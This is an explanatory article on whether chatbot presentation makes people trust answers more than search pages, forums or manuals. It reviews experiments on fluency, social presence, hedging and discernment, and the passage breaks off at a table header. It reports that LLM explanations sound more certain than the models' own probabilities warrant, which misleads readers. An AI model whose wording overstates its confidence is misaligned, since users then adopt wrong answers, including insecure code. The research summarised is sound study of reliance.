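# How conversational fluency shifts trust compared with search results and forums

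## What does a reader see in a chatbot answer, a search page, a forum thread and a manual?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to write answers to questions in ordinary language. A chatbot is an LLM that people use through a conversation, with or without web search. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, programmers and other technical readers have turned to chatbots for much of what they used to look up in search engines, official manuals and question-and-answer forums such as Stack Overflow. The older sources usually show where an answer came from, and sometimes who disagrees with it. A chatbot typically gives one well-written answer in one voice. Researchers in psychology, information science and software engineering study whether this change affects what people believe, how often they check answers, and how well they tell right answers from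 wrong ones.

### One question in four places

Suppose a Java programmer has a file in XML, a text format for structured data, with everything on a single line, and wants to add line breaks and indentation to make it easier to read. The Stack Overflow thread "How to pretty print xml from java?" covers this problem. *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution on Open-Source Software*, by Jallow, Schilling and colleagues, traces one of the thread's answers through more than a decade of changes.

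A user posted the answer on 12 August 2009, and the code was edited on 23 February 2011. Almost ten years after that edit, a commenter pointed out a security hole called XML external entity (XXE) injection. An XML document can contain a reference to something outside it, such as a file on the server. If a program follows that reference while tidying up a stranger's document, it may reveal the file's contents to the stranger. The commenter linked to an explanation by OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes guidance on web security, and a new version of the answer fixed the problem on 19 March 2021.

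Readers saw different things depending on the year. In 2012 the page showed working code and no sign of a problem. Developers of Apache Lucene-Solr, which is popular search software, added matching code to their project in January of that year, and Jallow and colleagues found the insecure version still there long afterwards. Later, the warning appeared below the faulty code for a time. The repaired code then replaced the faulty code on the page, because Stack Overflow displays only the latest version of a post and keeps earlier ones in an edit history.

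Readers see source cues around the code, meaning information about where an answer comes from, such as an author, a vote count, a link or an "AI" label. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (Chen, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) describes these cues on Stack Overflow. Every post has a date and a score based on other users' up-votes and down-votes. The person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Each up-vote on an answer earns its author ten points of reputation, and users with at least 20,000 points count as "trusted" and may edit other people's posts.

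These cues can conflict. In another thread that Jallow and colleagues examined, about copying a file on Android, the accepted answer had a score of 355, but three commenters warned that its code might fail to release the file after an error. The first warning came in April 2013, and the answer's author fixed the code in June 2017. For four years, a reader could find both an accept mark and an objection on the same page and had to decide which to trust.

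Most threads have far fewer answers and comments than this. The pages with a dozen rival answers and a long argument below them are for popular questions. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) reports 24 million questions, 35.8 million answers and over 91 million comments on the network, or about one and a half answers per question and one and a half comments per post.

A search page, by contrast, lists titles and short extracts under the names of sites, with old and new pages side by side. For the XML question, the results include a tutorial by Baeldung, a site of Java lessons, with one solution from Java's standard library and another from an external library. They also include a June 2004 post on Oracle's forum, *really no way to pretty print XML???*, in which the numbered account 843834 (2004) asked whether the standard library could do the job at all and pasted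 in code for Java 1.4.2. Readers can seldom tell from a title and two lines of text whether the code is safe or suits their version of Java, so they have to open the pages and compare them.

The manual, Oracle's *Java API for XML Processing (JAXP) Security Guide*, does list XXE injection among the best-known attacks on XML software, along with the "XML bomb", a document whose entities expand exponentially until the system can no longer work. One publisher is responsible for the text, and readers can't vote on it. But Oracle also has a separate edition for an older Java version, so readers need to know which one applies. The warning is in a chapter on security, which a programmer who only wants to add indentation has little reason to open.

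A chatbot answers the same question with code and some explanation. The programmer can paste in the actual file, name the Java version, ask for changes and get a new answer in seconds. To get help that specific on a forum, a user has to post a new question and wait. The chatbot may well add a warning about XXE injection unprompted, but if it doesn't, a passing expert has nowhere on the page to add one.

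| | Chatbot | Search page | Forum thread | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | One | A list of pages, often below an AI summary | One or more, ranked by score | One official text |
| Author | The product | A site name per result | A named user with a reputation | The publisher |
| Date | Usually none | On some results | On every post | A version number |
| Votes | None | None | A score, and an accept mark | None |
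| Objections | Only those the model writes | Only where the listed pages disagree | Comments and rival answers | Only the publisher's own warnings |
| Links | Some, mainly after a web search | On every result | Where users add them | Mostly within the manual |
| Fit to the reader's case | Written to order | The reader chooses | Fits the original asker | General |

The features in the forum column don't reliably protect readers from bad answers. Chen and colleagues labelled 1,429 Stack Overflow answers containing Java security code, posted between 2008 and 2017, and judged 45% of them insecure. The share was also 45% among answers that askers had accepted, so acceptance did not indicate whether an answer was secure. Insecure answers had a higher average score, 14 against 5, although a rank test found no reliable difference between the groups. Warnings were also scarce. The largest family of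 near-identical insecure snippets appeared in 32 answers, of which one included a warning from its author, six had a comment about the flaw, and 25 had neither. Security is a hard case for voting because few voters can tell whether code is safe, though most can tell whether it runs. The figures don't show how well votes identify code that simply works.

Users can also upvote advice that bypasses a safeguard. On some Linux systems, Python's package installer blocks changes to the system's own copy of Python because they can break things. In the Python community forum thread *The most popular advice on the internet for "error: externally-managed-environment"*, a contributor looked up what Stack Overflow users recommended. The most upvoted answer linked to the safe method, then explained how to override the check, permanently if desired. The second most upvoted answer explained how to rename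 the file that triggers the check. Other forum contributors argued over whether to blame package authors' instructions or users who never learned the basics. Readers of the thread see this dispute, but someone who just takes the command from the top Stack Overflow answer does not.

### Trust, reliance and being right

In everyday speech, "trust" covers several things that researchers measure separately. Trust in the strict sense is an attitude, a willingness to depend on a source that might be wrong. Perceived credibility is how accurate and believable a reader judges a particular piece of information to be. A programmer can distrust chatbots in general and still find today's answer convincing. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an answer or adopting it, for instance by pasting the code into a project, regardless of what the programmer says about trust in a questionnaire.

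Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) uses the terms this way for AI answers, but they also apply to forums. Anyone who copied the XML code in 2012 to use on strangers' documents overrelied on it. Someone who rejects the repaired version today because they half remember a story about a security hole underrelies on it.

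Overreliance and underreliance trade off against each other. If a source is right 90 times in 100, a reader who accepts everything adopts 10 wrong answers, while a reader who rejects everything avoids those 10 but loses the 90 right ones. A warning label that makes people more suspicious of every answer therefore reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the source errs and how much harm each kind of error does.

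Verification means checking an answer against another source or testing it. Technical readers have an advantage over people with a medical question, who can rarely try out an answer safely, but their tests can miss flaws. The insecure XML code passes the obvious test because it does indent the file. Only a test with a hostile document exposes the flaw, and a programmer has to know about the attack to think of running one.

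Discernment is the average credibility a reader gives to true items minus the average given to false ones. A reader who rates true answers at 70 on a scale of 100 and false ones at 50 has a discernment of 20. If a new format lifts those ratings to 80 and 60, the reader finds everything more credible, but discernment is still 20. If it lifts them to 80 and 70, discernment falls to 10.

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual rate of being right. A reader who answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 60 of them right is overconfident by 20 percentage points:

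overconfidence = average confidence − share correct = 80% − 60% = 20 points

An average like this can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a reader is 90% confident on 50 questions and 50% confident on another 50, and gets 35 right in each half. Average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, even though the reader is overconfident in the first half and underconfident in the second. Careful studies therefore compare confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence. Good calibration also does not guarantee discernment. A reader who assigns 60% confidence to every answer from a source that is right 60% of the time is well calibrated but cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

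### The channels run together

The table treats each source as a separate type, but readers now often meet mixtures. Most search engines show AI-generated summaries, even above the ordinary results, and chatbots search the web before they write, as Yazan and colleagues note. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 83% of respondents search online for answers and 70% ask an AI, so many use both. The company also complains that AI summaries and chatbots still draw on its users' answers without always crediting the people who wrote them.

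The same advice can reach three programmers in three forms. One opens the thread and finds the code with its date, its score and the comment about the hole. Another reads a two-line extract on a search page. The third gets a chatbot's rewritten version, which may be blended with other sources and may include a link. The warning about the hole reaches the third programmer only if the chatbot retrieves the comment or learned of the problem in training, and then includes the warning in its reply. Web access alone does not make a chatbot reliable. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which chatbots with web search still gave incorrect answers.

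All this means that the comparison between chatbots and search engines keeps changing. An experiment from 2023 might compare ChatGPT with a plain list of Google links, but in 2026 both sides are likely to include an LLM. Experiments that keep the wording fixed and vary only the presentation should stay relevant longer, because their results do not depend on how good a particular year's chatbot was.

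### Three claims about the chatbot form

Critics of chatbot advice tend to make three claims at once, though any of them could hold without the others.

One claim is that the chatbot form raises users' confidence. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which ChatGPT users reported more trust than Google users despite inconsistent answers. They also cite a 2025 study by Mayerhofer and colleagues, in which people who worked mainly with chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low. If a chatbot is right more often than the pages a search would have found, its users should be more confident. The claim is a criticism only if confidence rises more than accuracy does, which is a calibration problem.

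People also say that the conversational form reduces checking. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier studies of this, not all of which found harm. In a study of medical questions by Kim and colleagues (2024), participants with access to an AI checked facts less and did worse. In a study by Kaiser and colleagues (2025), participants were asked to pick the best of several options using either ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT users visited fewer outside websites, but their choices were no worse. Less checking does harm only when it lets through errors that a check would have caught.

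The remaining claim, that the form weakens discernment, is the most serious, because a reader who is more confident and checks less could still end up better off if they could tell good answers from bad ones just by reading them. Yazan and colleagues review a 2024 study by Anderl and colleagues in which a conversational presentation made information seem more credible than static text did and made people worse at spotting inaccuracies. To test the claim, an experiment has to show people both correct and incorrect answers in each format. An experiment with only correct answers can still measure confidence and checking, but not whether a reader would have noticed an error in the XML code.

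## Does a chatbot seem credible because it reads easily, or because it converses?

Readers might be more likely to believe a wrong answer from a chatbot than from another source for two reasons. First, chatbots write clear, orderly prose, and people tend to believe text that feels easy to read and understand, a quality psychologists call processing fluency. Second, chatbots reply to questions much as a person would, which can produce social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being rather than reading a page. In ordinary conversation, people assume that the other person is trying to tell the truth, and they may assume the same of software.

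Experiments that change the format but keep the words the same suggest that chatbots seem credible more because they converse than because they read easily, though the effects are modest and none of the experiments used programming questions. If conversation is the main reason, showing the same words on a plain page would help reduce overreliance, but if ease of reading is, any well-written page has the same problem, including a good manual.

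### Legible statements and repeated statements

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether people are more likely to believe a statement when its letters are easier to see. The researchers showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile". Half named well-known cities, and half named obscure ones whose location most students could only guess. Half of the statements about obscure cities were false. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stand out on a white background, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. Students called the fainter statements true about as often as chance would predict, and called the clearly visible ones true significantly more often.

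The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average). Repetition had a larger effect, about half a standard deviation, in a 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues.

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) ran the first experiment on repetition, reported in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. Participants read 60 plausible claims about politics, sports, the arts and other subjects, and gave each one a rating for how sure they felt about its truth or falsehood. Few students would have known the answers. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) gives two examples: lithium is the lightest of all metals (true), and the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947 (false, it was 1949). Participants gave ratings on three occasions,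 two weeks apart, and some of the statements were repeated each time. Ratings rose for the repeated statements and stayed level for the rest.

Psychologists now call the tendency to believe repeated statements more the illusory truth effect. In a 1977 experiment, repetition raised ratings of true and false statements alike, so participants found both more credible but were not clearly worse at telling them apart.

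According to Schwarz et al. (2021), a review of several decades of fluency research, repeating the claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean makes people more likely to accept it, even if they know that the Pacific is larger. Zhang and Schwarz (2020) found that people also more readily believe a claim they haven't seen before when it consists of phrases that often occur together in the language. LLMs are trained on huge amounts of text to predict which words come next, so their answers probably contain many such phrases. This could make a chatbot's claims feel familiar whether or not they are correct, though Zhang and Schwarz did not test this.

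### Why people take ease as a sign of truth

Schwarz et al. list five questions that people use to judge a claim: does it fit with what they already know, is it consistent with itself, does it come from a credible source, do other people agree, and is there enough evidence? A reader can answer each question by checking the facts, which takes time, or by going on how the claim feels. Ease of reading can mislead, but it is a real clue, because a claim that clashes with a reader's knowledge takes longer to read and a story that contradicts itself is harder to follow.

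Stack Overflow's reputation scores, votes and comments help readers judge the source of an answer and whether others agree with it. A chatbot's reply offers little information about either, so its readers may rely more on how the answer feels. That feeling still affects trust when people have information about the source. Silva and colleagues (2017), whose work Schwarz et al. describe, ran ten experiments on eBay sellers with high or low reputation ratings and screen names that were easy or hard to pronounce. Good ratings and easy names each raised trust by similar amounts, and the effects were additive.

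When is it reasonable to rely on ease? Reber and Unkelbach answer with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)]

Reber and Unkelbach focus on ease that comes from repetition, and they assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy to read. Under that assumption, the probability that an easy statement is true equals the share of true statements among all those a person has come across. If most of the statements people meet are true, then most of the easy ones are too, and believing them is a sensible policy.

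Their worked example has 100 familiar statements, of which 90 are true. Suppose people accept 60% of them, roughly the share that students accepted in an experiment by Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), and are equally likely to accept true and false ones. They accept 54 true statements and reject 4 false ones, so 58 of their 100 judgements are right. That is better than tossing a coin, but ease has not helped them find the 10 false statements. Someone who accepted all 100 would be right 90 times.

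Ease of reading helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if the right ones are easier to read. Suppose 70% of the answers on a forum are right, and 80% of the right answers but only 40% of the wrong ones read smoothly, because people who understand a problem tend to explain it better. The chance that a smooth answer is right is then 0.56 ÷ (0.56 + 0.12), or 82%. Now suppose a chatbot is also right 70% of the time but writes all its answers equally smoothly. Readers who judge it as they would the forum will be 82% confident in answers that are right only 70% of the time. These numbers are invented, and smoothness may be a weaker sign of accuracy on real forums, but the example shows how a reasonable rule can fail when the source changes.

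### When readers stop relying on ease

People rely less on how easy or hard something feels to process once they notice that the feeling has an irrelevant cause. Schwarz et al. cite Novemsky and colleagues (2007), who found that a hard-to-read font no longer affected people's choices once they realised that the font was causing the difficulty. Someone who remembers that a chatbot writes smoothly whether or not it is right might discount its smoothness in the same way. Warning people beforehand also weakens the effect of repetition, but does not remove it. Time pressure and distraction make people rely more on their feelings, while a strong wish to be accurate makes them rely more on the content, but most of the evidence for this concerns how easily people recall things, not how easily they read them.

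Readers can also get used to easy text. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, argue that a change in ease influences judgement more than its level does. In their 2008 experiment with Dechêne, participants were more likely to believe a high-contrast statement than a low-contrast one, but only when its contrast differed from that of the statements before it. Similarly, Dechêne and colleagues (2009) found that repeated statements seemed truer when new ones were mixed in, but not when the whole list consisted of repeats. If this holds for longer texts, smooth prose should do little to make chatbot answers more believable to someone who reads them all day. It is more likely to sway someone who turns to a chatbot just after struggling through a long forum thread.

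People can even learn to treat ease of reading as a sign that a statement is false. Unkelbach (2007) trained participants on statements whose truth was already known, and for one group all the easy-to-read statements were false. When these participants later judged unfamiliar statements, they believed the hard-to-read ones more. Researchers disagree about whether this learning transfers to other kinds of ease. Reber and Unkelbach report that participants who had learned it from colour contrast also applied it to repeated statements. Schwarz et al. cite later experiments by Silva and colleagues (2016) in which it did not reliably transfer, and they doubt that it lasts outside the laboratory. A few bad experiences with smooth answers may make programmers warier of them, but these experiments give little reason to count on it.

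One well-known finding about difficulty has only partly replicated. Song and Schwarz (2009) found that people thought invented food additives were more harmful when their names were hard to pronounce. Bahník and Vranka (2017) got the same result with the original names but not with new ones. Several other studies of additives and medicines had reused the original names, so they don't show that the effect is general. Schwarz et al. suggest, among other explanations, that the new names included misspelled names of real medicines, which may have felt familiar despite being hard to pronounce. These explanations are reasonable, but they came after the result. The illusory truth effect has much stronger support, since many laboratories have reproduced it with many kinds of statement.

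### The same answers as a web page, a chat and a voice

In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) presented the same answers in different formats. They ran two online experiments in 2023 with a total of 1,222 people in the UK. Each person got all the answers from one apparent source: a static page that looked like Wikipedia, a ChatGPT window in which the reply typed itself out, or an Alexa speaker that read the reply aloud. The researchers wrote the answers themselves, using Wikipedia articles and other reliable texts, so the quality of ChatGPT's own answers in 2023 did not affect the results.

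Experiment 1 had six questions, such as what appendicitis is and how many people died on the Titanic. Half of each person's answers were accurate, and the other half contained two to four errors. Some errors were factual, and others were contradictions that a careful reader could catch without knowing the subject. For instance, the faulty answer about meeting a wolf recommended making loud noises to avoid being noticed. After each answer, people rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable it was.

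People found the voice assistant's answers more credible than the same answers on the static page, and they were worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones. The results for text chat were less clear. In Experiment 1 (556 participants after exclusions), people's ability to tell accurate from inaccurate answers did not differ reliably between the chat and the static page (p = 0.21, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five). In Experiment 2 (666 participants), they were worse at it in the chat (p = 0.029).

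The result of Experiment 2 is more convincing than its p-value alone suggests, partly because the researchers predicted it from patterns in Experiment 1 before they collected the data. The change of topics between the experiments is also unlikely to explain the chat's poor result. The researchers dropped two topics that had given odd results in Experiment 1, the wolf and the number of bones in the body. People using the chat or the voice assistant had found the faulty bones text slightly more credible than the accurate one, so dropping it removed a case in which the chat did badly. Still, only one of the two results on text chat is clear.

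Brand names did not affect the results in Experiment 2, where half of the people saw versions without the ChatGPT, Alexa or Wikipedia names. When Anderl and colleagues asked how trustworthy each type of source was in general, people ranked encyclopedias first, even though they found the chatbot's particular answers more credible. The general ratings date from ChatGPT's first year and may be different now that far more people use chatbots.

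### Which feelings went with belief

After the last answer, participants rated the whole experience. The table gives the averages for Experiment 1, then Experiment 2. The first three rows use a scale from 1 to 7, and effort uses a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Static page | Text chat | Voice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing fluency | 5.97 / 5.90 | 5.95 / 5.77 | 5.61 / 5.45 |
| Social presence | 2.49 / 2.56 | 3.72 / 3.53 | 3.41 / 3.26 |
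| Enjoyment | 5.24 / 4.53 | 4.96 / 4.99 | 4.60 / 4.32 |
| Mental effort | 85.9 / 72.8 | 85.1 / 75.2 | 86.9 / 77.5 |

Ease of reading does not explain why people found the chat more credible than the static page, because they did not find the chat easier to read. Fluency ratings were practically equal in Experiment 1 and, if anything, slightly lower for the chat in Experiment 2. Enjoyment does not explain it either, because the static page scored higher in one experiment and the chat in the other. People also did not report putting less effort into the chat. Only social presence was rated clearly higher for the chat in both experiments, by 1.23 and 0.97 points.

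Utz, a co-author of the 2024 experiments, explains in *Hearing or Reading* how this feeling could affect belief. In Utz's account of an earlier study of voice assistants, a human-like voice makes people feel that they are interacting with an intelligent being. They then behave as they would in a conversation, assuming that what they hear is true and not asking for sources. People in a conversation expect each other to say what they believe to be true, a convention the philosopher Paul Grice called the "maxim of quality." Text that appears as if it were being typed in reply to a question may trigger the same expectation without a voice. Speech has a further disadvantage, Utz points out, because listeners can't easily go back over what they have just heard.

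To test this explanation, Anderl and colleagues used mediation analysis, a method for estimating how much of an effect runs through some intermediate feeling. It measures how much the format changes the feeling, and how strongly the feeling goes with credibility when format stays the same. The product of the two is the indirect effect. What the feelings leave unexplained is the direct effect:

total effect = direct effect + sum of the indirect effects

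In both experiments, the conversational formats had more social presence, which went with higher credibility, and less fluency, which went with lower credibility. These two effects partly cancelled out, so accounting for them left the effect of format about as large as before. In a hypothetical example, if a conversational format raised credibility by 0.30 points, with higher social presence contributing +0.10 and lower fluency −0.08, the remaining direct effect would be 0.28. Social presence therefore looks like one contributor, but most of the credibility gap between the formats remains unexplained by this analysis.

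The analysis has other weaknesses. Its main comparison sets the static page against the chat and the voice assistant combined, and most of the drop in fluency came from the voice assistant. It accounts for how credible people found the answers overall, but not for how well they told good answers from bad ones. The researchers also did not vary the feelings directly. People rated them after judging all the answers, so someone who found the answers convincing may have remembered them as clearer. Anderl and colleagues suggest experiments that would change these feelings, such as giving the text formats a less readable font or reminding readers of the static page that humans wrote it.

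A larger limitation is that participants only watched a recording of someone else's question and the reply, on a topic they had not chosen. Anderl and colleagues expect real conversations to have a stronger effect, because taking part should increase social presence. That is plausible, but real users can also ask a follow-up question and catch the chatbot in a contradiction, which would weaken the effect. The recording also controlled how fast the words appeared, so part of the difference between the chat and the static page may come from timing.

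### An article, a chatbot and a forum

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, added discussion forums, the format that matters most for technical questions. Each of their 405 participants in Poland saw four short health texts in a single format, as pictures of an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a discussion forum. Two of the texts were true: soaking the feet in warm water helps to reduce a fever, and vitamin C supplements do not prevent infections. Two were false: one promoted urine therapy, and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. Participants rated the credibility of each text from 1 to 5.

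| Format | True texts | False texts | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| Chatbot | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

Discernment, the gap between ratings of true and false texts, was about half as large for the chatbot as for the article, and smaller still for the forum. True texts scored about the same in every format, but false texts scored 0.39 points higher in the chatbot and 0.66 points higher in the forum than in the article. The chatbot's increase is close to half a standard deviation, several times the effect of legibility in the 1999 experiment.

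The average ratings would not have shown this. Across all four texts, the chatbot's ratings were not reliably higher than the article's, although Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero had predicted they would be. Researchers who looked only at overall credibility would have concluded that the chatbot format was harmless.

People believed false claims even more when the claims seemed to come from forum users, which is hard to explain by anything special about AI. The "machine heuristic", the idea that people see computers as more objective than humans, can't explain it. Experience with chatbots also didn't seem to matter much. Among the 146 people who saw the chatbot version, there was almost no correlation (0.01) between how often they used LLMs and the ratings they gave.

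Social presence fits better, since people also talk to each other on forums, but Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero measured neither social presence nor fluency. They suggest that articles encourage people to think more carefully, whereas conversational formats encourage quick judgements. They also draw on the "Spinozan" theory of belief, in which understanding a claim means accepting it at first, and rejecting it takes a second step that needs time and attention. If a conversational format makes people skip the second step, false claims should become more credible and true ones should not change, which is what happened. In the 2024 experiments, though, people reported putting as much effort into the chat as into the static page, which doesn't support this account.

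The formats also differed in ways unrelated to conversation. The article had a photograph and sharing buttons. The forum had voting controls, a thread layout and a username that suggested expertise in health, so some participants may have thought they were reading a doctor's advice. That could explain much of the forum's lead over the chatbot. The photograph is less likely to explain the differences in belief. In experiments that Schwarz et al. cite, photographs that help people picture a claim make them more likely to believe it, even if the photographs prove nothing. Yet people believed the article's false texts least.

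Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero do not report whether any reply on the forum page disputed the false claim. If none did, the page resembles the Stack Overflow thread on XML in 2012, years before a commenter pointed out the security hole, and the result does not apply to threads that contain a correction. If one did, the result is much worse for forums, because people believed the claim anyway.

The sample and the texts also call for some caution. The study used only four texts, and one of the "true" ones may have deserved a doubtful rating, because the evidence for warm foot baths is weaker than the evidence on vitamin C. Most participants were women, and many were students. The researchers also excluded 49 people who could not say afterwards which format they had seen. The forum group ended up with 118 people, compared with 141 and 146 in the others. If forum readers failed this check more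 often, those who remained may have paid unusual attention to the format.

### Why one experiment found no difference

Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, found no reliable difference in how people rated text across three formats. In July 2023 they showed 606 English speakers four short texts, about the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate, in a ChatGPT window, on a Wikipedia page or as plain text. The median trustworthiness rating was 4.25 out of 5 in all three formats. Ratings of competence, clarity and engagement did not differ reliably either.

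Huschens and colleagues may have found no effect of conversational format because all their texts were accurate. In the Polish experiment, format also made no difference to true texts, only to false ones. Anderl and colleagues suggest instead that the still images used by Huschens and colleagues made the conversational side of ChatGPT less noticeable. That seems less likely, because the Polish experiment also used still images and did find an effect.

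This experiment varied the prose, which the other experiments held constant. For each topic, it used the introduction of the Wikipedia article and a version of similar length by GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Each participant read two texts of each kind. Participants rated GPT-3.5's texts as clearer and more engaging, spent about 5% less time per word on them, and made no more mistakes on comprehension questions. But they did not rate those texts as more competent or trustworthy.

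This experiment is the closest one here to a direct test of whether a chatbot's readable prose makes people believe it, and it found no such effect. The test was not strict, because trustworthiness ratings were already above 4 out of 5, leaving little room for an increase, and the two versions differed in content as well as style. Current models also write differently from GPT-3.5. Still, if smoother prose had a large effect on trust, some of it should have been visible.

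### What ease of reading can still explain

Experiments that use the same words in every format provide little evidence about the effect of good writing, because they deliberately remove most differences in writing. They show that format can affect belief even when the text is equally easy to read. Outside the laboratory, the writing changes with the format, and normally differs in length, certainty and warmth. The forum texts in the Polish experiment matched the article in length and structure, but a real forum answer may be terse, badly spelled or split across three comments.

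These experiments may also understate the effect of ease, because each participant saw only one format. Wänke and Hansen argue that ease has the most influence when it changes. Programmers often go from a confusing thread to a clear chat, especially when a search has failed. An experiment in which the same people moved between formats would show whether the contrast makes them more likely to believe what they read.

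Repetition could also make a claim seem credible by making it easier to process, and this effect is better supported than that of legibility. A programmer may see a claim in a search engine's AI summary, again in a chatbot's first answer, and again each time the chatbot refers back to it. By the third time, the claim is familiar and seems to come from several sources, even if every appearance draws on a single Stack Overflow post.

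How far these findings apply to technical advice depends on the kind of error. Participants in the repetition and legibility experiments mostly could not judge the statements from knowledge, and a programmer using an unfamiliar library is in the same position. Technical answers can also contain contradictions like the one in the wolf text, such as when the explanation describes one setting and the code uses another. A reader can catch these by rereading, and a format that encourages careful reading should help. But the insecure XML code contains no contradiction and looks as tidy as the repaired version, so a programmer who has never heard of the attack could read it slowly on a plain page and still believe it.

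## How do wording and argument change what people believe?

A chatbot can give the same insecure XML code with no explanation, with four paragraphs of reasons, or with an opening like "I'm not sure, but". The experiments on format deliberately excluded such differences. Other researchers have varied how long an answer is, how certain it sounds, how human it seems and how many facts it contains.

In these experiments, certainty and apparent evidence had the largest effects. An opening phrase can determine whether people use an answer, and arguments full of specific claims change more minds than storytelling or appeals to feeling. False claims can persuade people nearly as well as true ones. But most of the research uses trivia, exam questions, medicine or politics, and the results may not apply to code, which people can test in a way they can't test a political opinion.

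### Longer and surer explanations

An LLM assigns a probability to each word it might write next. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D and treat the highest as the model's confidence in its answer. Users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge the model's confidence from that text.

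The two main experiments had 301 participants in the US. Each person saw an LLM's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, answered exam questions in subjects such as physics and history, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

The researchers scored these estimates in two ways. Calibration error sorts the estimates into bands of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band:

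calibration error = Σ (share of estimates in band) × |average confidence in band − share correct in band|

A reader who is 20 points overconfident on half the questions and 20 points underconfident on the rest scores 0.20, because the errors don't cancel out. The other score, discrimination, is the chance that the reader gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect judgment scores 1.

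| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: readers, usual wording | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination: model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Discrimination: readers, usual wording | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
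| Discrimination: readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With the usual wording, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' own probabilities were a much better guide to which answers were right, so the explanations left out useful information.

Readers of the exam answers were also overconfident, but the choice of questions may explain part of that. The researchers picked questions from across the range of the model's confidence, which made the set unusually hard. GPT-4o mini correctly answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so someone who expected its normal accuracy would look overconfident. The choice of questions less easily explains why readers struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones, because a mix of easy and hard questions should have made the weak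 answers easier to spot.

In the second experiment, each answer began "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. People were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in those with none, and most confident when the explanation was long. But long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, as discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

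Steyvers and colleagues suggest that chatbots write this way because developers train them on people's preferences, and people prefer longer, more detailed answers. They also suggest that once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it. They did not test either idea in their experiment.

The "matched wording" rows come from a simulation. Participants saw the phrases in a balanced mix, and the researchers afterwards kept only the estimates where "I am not sure" appeared on an answer in which the model had low confidence, or "I am sure" on one in which it had high confidence. Both scores improved for all three models. The researchers chose the cut-off points that gave the best scores, although other cut-offs gave broadly similar results.

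The hedged explanations also differed in content. The researchers had asked the model to explain why it was unsure, and one short explanation ended by naming a different, wrong option as correct. Another experiment mostly avoided this problem by having the models rewrite their original explanations in a more or less certain tone, and it produced similar improvements.

Matched wording helped participants judge the chatbot, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate, because people who know an answer is doubtful still need a way to find a better one. On the exam questions, participants chose the LLM's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM was right on 39% of the same questions. Programmers can often find a better answer, for example by running the code or opening the manual.

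### Answers that begin with doubt

People can react very differently to phrases that look similar. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, recorded how often people relied on answers to trivia questions when different phrases introduced them. Participants relied on 96% of answers beginning "I am certain it's", 68% of those beginning "I'm fairly sure it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The task did not use real LLM answers, so participants probably had little besides the phrase to base their decision on.

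An AI's expressed doubt has a much weaker effect when people also see reasons and can look things up. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people in the US eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from Microsoft Copilot's replies in July 2023. Four of the eight answers were wrong. One group saw no expressions of doubt. In the other two, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with doubt, worded as "I'm not sure, but" for one group and impersonally, such as "It's not clear, but", for the other. A fourth group had no AI. Everyone could search the web.

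| | No doubt | "I'm not sure, but" | "It's not clear, but" | No AI |
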